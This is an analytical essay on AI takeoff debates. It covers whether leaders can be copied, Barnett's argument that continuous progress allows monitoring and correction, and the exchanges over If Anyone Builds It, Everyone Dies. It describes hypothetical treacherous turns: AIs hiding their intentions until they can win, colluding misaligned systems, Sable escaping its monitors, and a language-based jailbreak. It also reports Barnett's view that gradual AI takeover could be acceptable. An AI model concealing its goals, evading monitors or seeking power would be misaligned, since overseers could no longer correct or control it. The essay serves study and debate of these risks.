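In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland discussed the scenario's choice of a single leader. He said a closer race could make a big difference to the range of possible outcomes. Among other things, it would probably narrow the gap between what a company's AI can do internally and what outsiders have seen.

He also described an error in the original model, which assumed that an AI that doubles research productivity also doubles the rate of progress. This ignored that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The revised model in *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before then. The correction probably also weakens the case for a runaway leader, because the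 leading project reaches the harder discoveries first.

### Can the followers copy?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers how a country might come to dominate through economic growth alone. If growth accelerates as economies get larger, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one, and its lead widens without a jump. But the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to be safe from such a bloc. Davidson thought leadership in AI might raise the United States' share that high.

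Davidson found the objection that followers can copy the leader more convincing. The leader has to discover new technologies, while its followers can take apart a chip or a robot, or train their own models on the outputs of the leader's AI. To stop them, a government would have to prevent its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. He thought the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to block copying, but was unsure whether it would.

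A single company could coordinate more easily but would start much further behind. Davidson imagined one that had acquired $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, and had nine months before its rivals caught up in AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI and said he would bet against the company. He later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible if AI had already rapidly improved its own software.

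In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo argued that copying happens at human speed. If China's technology were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still take about as long as they do now to dissect a Chinese product and work out how to make it. A six-month lead would then equal about fifty years of ordinary military progress. Davidson asked why, if both sides had very capable AI, copying should speed up less than inventing. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up just as much. He had been imagining that only the leader had superintelligence, or at least that the followers' AIs were much worse.

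Davidson and Kokotajlo therefore disagreed mainly about how good the followers' AIs would be and how long the followers would have to catch up. Davidson accepted that six months might be a huge gap during an explosive period of software progress, but thought the followers could recover if building up industry took many more years. Kokotajlo expected industry to grow too quickly for that. But he didn't think a head start would always be enough. He began to give the example of Israel, with 5 percent of the world's computing power, reaching superintelligence six months before the United States, then withdrew it because the United States had more than ten times as much computing power and would catch up quickly.

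### The gap in 2026

The gaps between AI models do not suggest that a leader is steadily pulling away. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. When the index is converted into months in the same way, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have at different times been slightly ahead of the frontier's trend line and five to seven months behind it. Anthropic has ranged from about one month to seven months behind.

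The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

A constant lag also produces a larger gap than it used to. When METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, a four-month lag meant a gap of a factor of about 1.5, and at the newer doubling time of 3.6 months it means a factor of about 2.2. That is still far below the factor of 64 in the example with monthly doubling.

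These comparisons also can't rule out a large hidden lead, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. In the *AI 2027* scenario, such an index would have missed OpenBrain's two strongest models until the company released a cheaper version of one of them in July 2027.

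## Does continuous progress make advanced AI safer?

Barnett thought continuous progress made the risks of advanced AI easier to manage. People who cite *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* for the idea that a continuous takeoff can still be dangerous rely on its claims about speed and power. Its last part instead supports the view that continuity reduces the danger. There, Barnett objects to people who say they needn't settle the takeoff question because AI safety work is valuable in either case.

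Barnett shows why the question matters with the example of the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its operators once they can no longer modify it. Developers could try to ensure that no system ever lies about its intentions, or they could monitor deployed systems and shut down any that pursue unintended goals. If a newly deployed AI might suddenly become far more capable than the rest of civilisation, developers have to get its values right the first time. If each AI is only slightly better than the ones before it, including the ones that monitor it, Barnett found the second approach more promising. A failure would then look less like world domination and more like Windows Vista, the unpopular operating system that Microsoft launched in 2007 and replaced within three years.

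Barnett accepted that AGI would differ from today's products in important ways. He concluded that if continuous takeoff is more likely, researchers should focus on problems that nobody can solve as they come up.

### How strong is the newest system?

The argument assumes that no system will have more power than all earlier projects put together, which Barnett's definition doesn't guarantee. Suppose each generation of AI is a fixed multiple as powerful as the last, every older generation is still running, and their power adds up. If the multiple is 1.5, the older generations together have twice the power of the newest. If it is 2, they are evenly matched, and if it is 3, the newest has twice the power of the older ones combined. Growth is steady in each case, so the premise can fail without any break in the trend. If companies retire their old models, it fails at a lower multiple.

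A decisive lead would defeat it more directly. If the leader's newest system is 64 times as capable as its rival's best, as in the example with monthly doubling, only the leader's own older systems could restrain it. If the leader missed a defection, nobody outside the company would be strong enough to correct the mistake. Barnett allows for such leads in the same post but doesn't discuss how they would affect his case for fixing problems as they arise.

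### Would weak systems give themselves away?

A commenter pointed out that an AI which can't win by defecting has no reason to defect. It might blend in with the earlier systems, subtly influence later ones to share its aims, and wait. If the usual way of building AIs makes them misaligned, most of the AIs in use will eventually be misaligned, and developers can't easily use them to shut down the defectors. The commenter agreed that a continuous takeoff gives more warning, because some weaker systems would presumably defect early.

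Barnett answered that failed defections would come before the first successful one, and that developers would learn from the failures and patch later systems. If a system could hide its intentions indefinitely, he would already count that as a successful defection. He added that he was "definitely not endorsing this as a normative standard for safety".

For this to work, some AI has to try to deceive its operators before it is good enough to get away with it. Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that this would happen in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on *Takeoff speeds* and the conversation that followed. He imagined an AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would exist before an AI that can hide everything, though perhaps by only two hours, and it would do nothing suspicious, to avoid getting caught. An AI's ability to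 conceal can therefore improve smoothly while its behaviour changes abruptly from waiting to attacking.

Yudkowsky also expected cruder signs to appear earlier and people to misread them. A weaker AI that only partly understands its situation would start avoiding some behaviour its operators would detect as bad. The operators would most likely be pleased that it knew what they disapproved of. If they recognised the danger, he thought they would stop, try and fail to align the system, and then either go ahead anyway or watch somebody else do so.

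The 95 percent example assumes that the AI knows how good its concealment is. An AI that overestimates its concealment will act too early, and with many different systems in use, this will probably happen at some point. So Barnett's expectation of failed defections seems reasonable. But the systems that get caught will tend to be the overconfident ones, and a patch that works on them may do little about an AI that judges its chances better.

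### Would developers know how to fix what they found?

Another commenter on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* asked for examples of alignment failures that would be easy to solve if developers had a reproducible demonstration. None of the research under way in 2019 seemed to the commenter to be about such problems. The commenter imagined programmers repeatedly patching a bad reward function (the score an AI learns to maximise). Each time they ruled out one bad strategy, the AI would switch to the nearest one they hadn't ruled out.

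Detecting misalignment might also be much easier than curing it. One participant described a project that takes safety seriously and is several years ahead of its less careful competitors. Its systems keep failing their tests, and the developers don't know how to fix the underlying problems. They might lose their lead, ignore some of the tests, or keep patching until they or their system find a loophole that lets it pass. Another participant thought a perfectly reliable test would be extremely useful during training, because developers could rewind to the point where the AI became misaligned and work out what went wrong. Both doubted that real tests would be that reliable.

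Companies would also have a financial incentive to deploy misaligned systems. Suppose developers don't know how to build aligned superhuman AIs but can easily build misaligned ones that are individually too weak to take over. These AIs mostly follow instructions, because a takeover attempt would fail, so they are very profitable. Each company that deploys more of them adds a little to everyone's risk and keeps the revenue for itself. If twenty companies each deploy systems with 6 percent of the power needed to take over, no company's systems could do it alone, but together they have 120 percent. The commenter who raised this possibility expected a cascade of failures once the total passed a hard-to-predict threshold.

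This is probably the most damaging of the 2019 objections, because humans lose control even if Barnett's premise holds and no single system ever outweighs the rest. It does require the misaligned systems to act together, or at least to fail together, which is more likely if they are copies of a few models or were trained similarly. Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (December 2020) discusses how alike the AIs in a takeoff would be. It links to *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, but similarity is a separate question from continuity, since a smooth takeoff could involve many different systems or thousands of nearly identical ones. Kulveit's *Continuity assumptions* also links to the post but uses "continuous" in a different sense.

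### Using continuity to argue for caution and for speed

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 post that lists Barnett's as further reading, applies the distinction to the history of arguments for AI risk. Early arguments often featured a single "seed" AI that improves itself extremely quickly, while later ones described more moderate scenarios. Some observers thought the basic assumptions had changed completely. The post argues that people had only become less confident in a discontinuous takeoff, and it treats a fast but continuous takeoff as a separate possibility. On this reading, someone can stop expecting sudden jumps and still have most of the old reasons to worry.

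*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs an argument for the opposite policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that many people at the company thought AGI would be safest if it came soon and takeoff was slow. The post fills in the reasoning for this view, although its authors don't fully accept the conclusion. One step, which is close to Barnett's argument, is that developers will probably have to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and this is more likely to work if the two generations are similar, even if takeoff is relatively fast. After a jump in capabilities, the safety measures that exist at the time might no longer work.

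The post then argues for building AI sooner to make takeoff continuous, whereas Barnett had discussed what researchers should do if takeoff is continuous. Its reasoning is that if companies hold back while computing power accumulates, somebody may later use all of it at once and cause a jump. Building sooner would use up the surplus and give researchers more time with systems that are powerful but not yet AGI, when safety work would be most informative.

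A commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can, however, make takeoff start sooner. The objection seems right, so a company could give up years of preparation and still not get the gradual takeoff it hoped for. The post lists the difficulty of alignment among its most important cruxes. Extra months with powerful AI are worth much less if nobody can make progress on aligning it.

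### One chance or several?

The dispute returned in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, partly because humanity would get only one chance to align it. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for Asterisk, Clara Collier thought this depended on a sudden leap to something so unlike existing AI that studying today's systems would be useless. If progress is continuous, even if relatively fast, she wrote, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

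Max Harms of MIRI, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), answered that continuous progress needn't be slow, which had been Barnett's first point in 2019. *AI 2027* extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion. Harms also thought that the number of chances didn't depend on the speed of progress. If astronomers detect an asteroid too late to try deflecting it twice, earlier work on spacecraft is still relevant, but a failed attempt kills everyone. Similarly, people can learn from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they won't have experience with one strong enough to succeed.

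In a long reply, Collier withdrew her most extreme statement of what the book's argument required, but still thought it needed a radical discontinuity. She argued that Harms was assuming too much, because it isn't obvious that every misaligned superintelligence would be capable of taking over the world. That would depend on the world as well as on the AI. For example, the bioengineering in the book's takeover story might fail without a long series of real experiments. She expected a period in which a wide range of AIs could outdo human experts but couldn't defeat humanity on their own, and thought a lot would depend on how people responded during it.

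Collier argued that gradual progress gives people a fairly good reason to think they might survive, though she didn't claim it would make everything fine. She objected that the book presents extinction as nearly certain. She drew on Buck Shlegeris's review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, which examines the assumption that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's. Shlegeris had once used that assumption to argue for AI risk, before he started to change his mind about takeoff speeds. He didn't think Yudkowsky and Soares were trying to rely on it. But if less powerful AIs have already transformed research and security before superintelligence arrives, today's defences are a poor guide to what it would face.

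Much of the argument was about Sable, the AI in the book's story. During sixteen hours of overnight computation, Sable begins to think in ways that its company's monitoring tools can't follow, and plans its escape. Collier considered this a jump. A commenter replied that earlier models in the story had probably had similar thoughts without being able to act on them, and that Sable's technical advances were no more dramatic than those separating recent GPT models. Another commenter agreed that the oversight tools fail suddenly, but thought that an update that scrambled the AI's reasoning could have defeated them without making the AI more capable.

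That possibility is a serious problem for Barnett's 2019 argument, which relied on existing AIs to monitor new ones that were only slightly better. A small difference in how the new ones think may be enough to make the monitors useless. The book gives a modest real example. Companies trained their models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around this training by asking in Portuguese.

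### Does there have to be a critical try?

In the comments on Harms's post, Barnett said he thought foom was essential to the case for doom, because without it developers would not have to get any single system right the first time. He expected successive waves of AI to take over more and more of the running of the world, with developers correcting faults between releases. He said they had already done this with chatbots such as "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He compared the process to the genetic engineering of humans. Engineered people might become smarter with each advance and gradually come to hold most positions of power, without there being a single moment when somebody created "the superhuman".

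By then, people on opposing sides were using different parts of the 2019 post. Harms argued that continuous progress could be fast, and Barnett argued that it allowed people to correct their mistakes.

Someone replied to Barnett that a critical try is the first attempt at which an alignment failure would make people lose control of the world, at whatever level of intelligence that happens. Barnett's view amounts to denying that such a try will ever come, because people will be able to contain each failure and try again. That's coherent, but it requires containment to work every time. Another commenter thought that the point of no return might come long before any visible takeover. So much of the stock market already depended on AI investment, the commenter said, that people were using this as an argument against a ban, and five more years of gradual progress could make AI even harder to stop.

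The philosopher William MacAskill made a fuller case for learning as AI advances. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes his review of the book, in which he complains that it skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He expected humans to align or control a system slightly below AGI, use it to help align AGI, and then use both to help align the next system. The older AIs in Barnett's post serve mainly as monitors, but MacAskill also saw them as a potentially vast source of labour for alignment research.

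MacAskill also borrowed a distinction from Christiano, who accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but said they can still learn something from experiments and failures before it. This distinction removes much of the apparent disagreement. Harms had already said that studying weaker systems would probably help, and Collier had never claimed that people could lose the world to an AI, survive, and try again. They still disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will apply to strong ones.

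Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect the lessons to be unreliable because an AI that developers can test safely doesn't believe it has a realistic option of killing everyone, while the AI that matters does. A defender of the book compared this to a general whose army grows steadily by one soldier a day. His loyalty while he commands ten soldiers is poor evidence of what he will do once he has enough for a coup.

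The comparison shows that small steps aren't sufficient alone. But while the army grows, a government can, for example, have the general watched or give soldiers to his rivals, and MacAskill's plan depends on doing something similar with AI. The plan would fail if the rivals were disloyal too, which is the 2019 worry about a world full of misaligned systems. The general also doesn't know exactly how many soldiers he needs. If he rebels too soon, the government gets the kind of failed defection Barnett was counting on, provided it survives the attempt and draws the right conclusion.

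### What Barnett came to think

In May 2023, Barnett described the AI catastrophe he found most likely, which he called his "modal tale of AI doom". In it, AI improves incrementally, and the share of economic output produced by AI and robots rises from 10 percent to nearly all of it within one to ten years. Humans retire and hand over real power while keeping their titles. At first, almost all the AIs are content to work for them, but the AIs' values drift over time and they eventually stop listening to humans. Barnett thought this was somewhat likely and would be very bad. He wasn't sure what to do about it, since it would happen "despite near-perfect alignment, and no deception".

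The scenario is hard to reconcile with his optimism in 2019, when he expected people to catch misbehaving systems and shut them down. In this scenario, there is no misbehavior to catch until humans have already given up the means to shut the systems down. His main reason for hope was that honest AIs could predict the outcome and advise people on how to avoid it. He also listed ways this could fail, including that people might ignore the advice or fail to coordinate on following it. Later in 2023, he put the chance that AIs would suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone at a single-digit percentage, and gave a higher figure for human extinction or disempowerment from any cause.

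Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. In 2025 a critic compared the 2023 comment with his more recent writing and accused him of going from fearing this future to calling it inevitable and good. Barnett said that his views had changed, but less than the critic supposed, and that he had chosen his words poorly in 2023. He objected morally to AIs seizing power by violent or unlawful means. If they gained it gradually, through legal rights, trade and voluntary agreements, he thought the result would probably be good, or at least morally neutral.

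So he still expected a gradual transition, but no longer thought humans had to stay in charge for it to be acceptable. He also wanted it to come sooner, because he believed faster AI development would bring medical advances that could save billions of lives. He considered a violent takeover possible but unlikely, and didn't think a pause would make it much less likely. Even if a pause did reduce the risk, he thought the benefits of going faster justified taking it.
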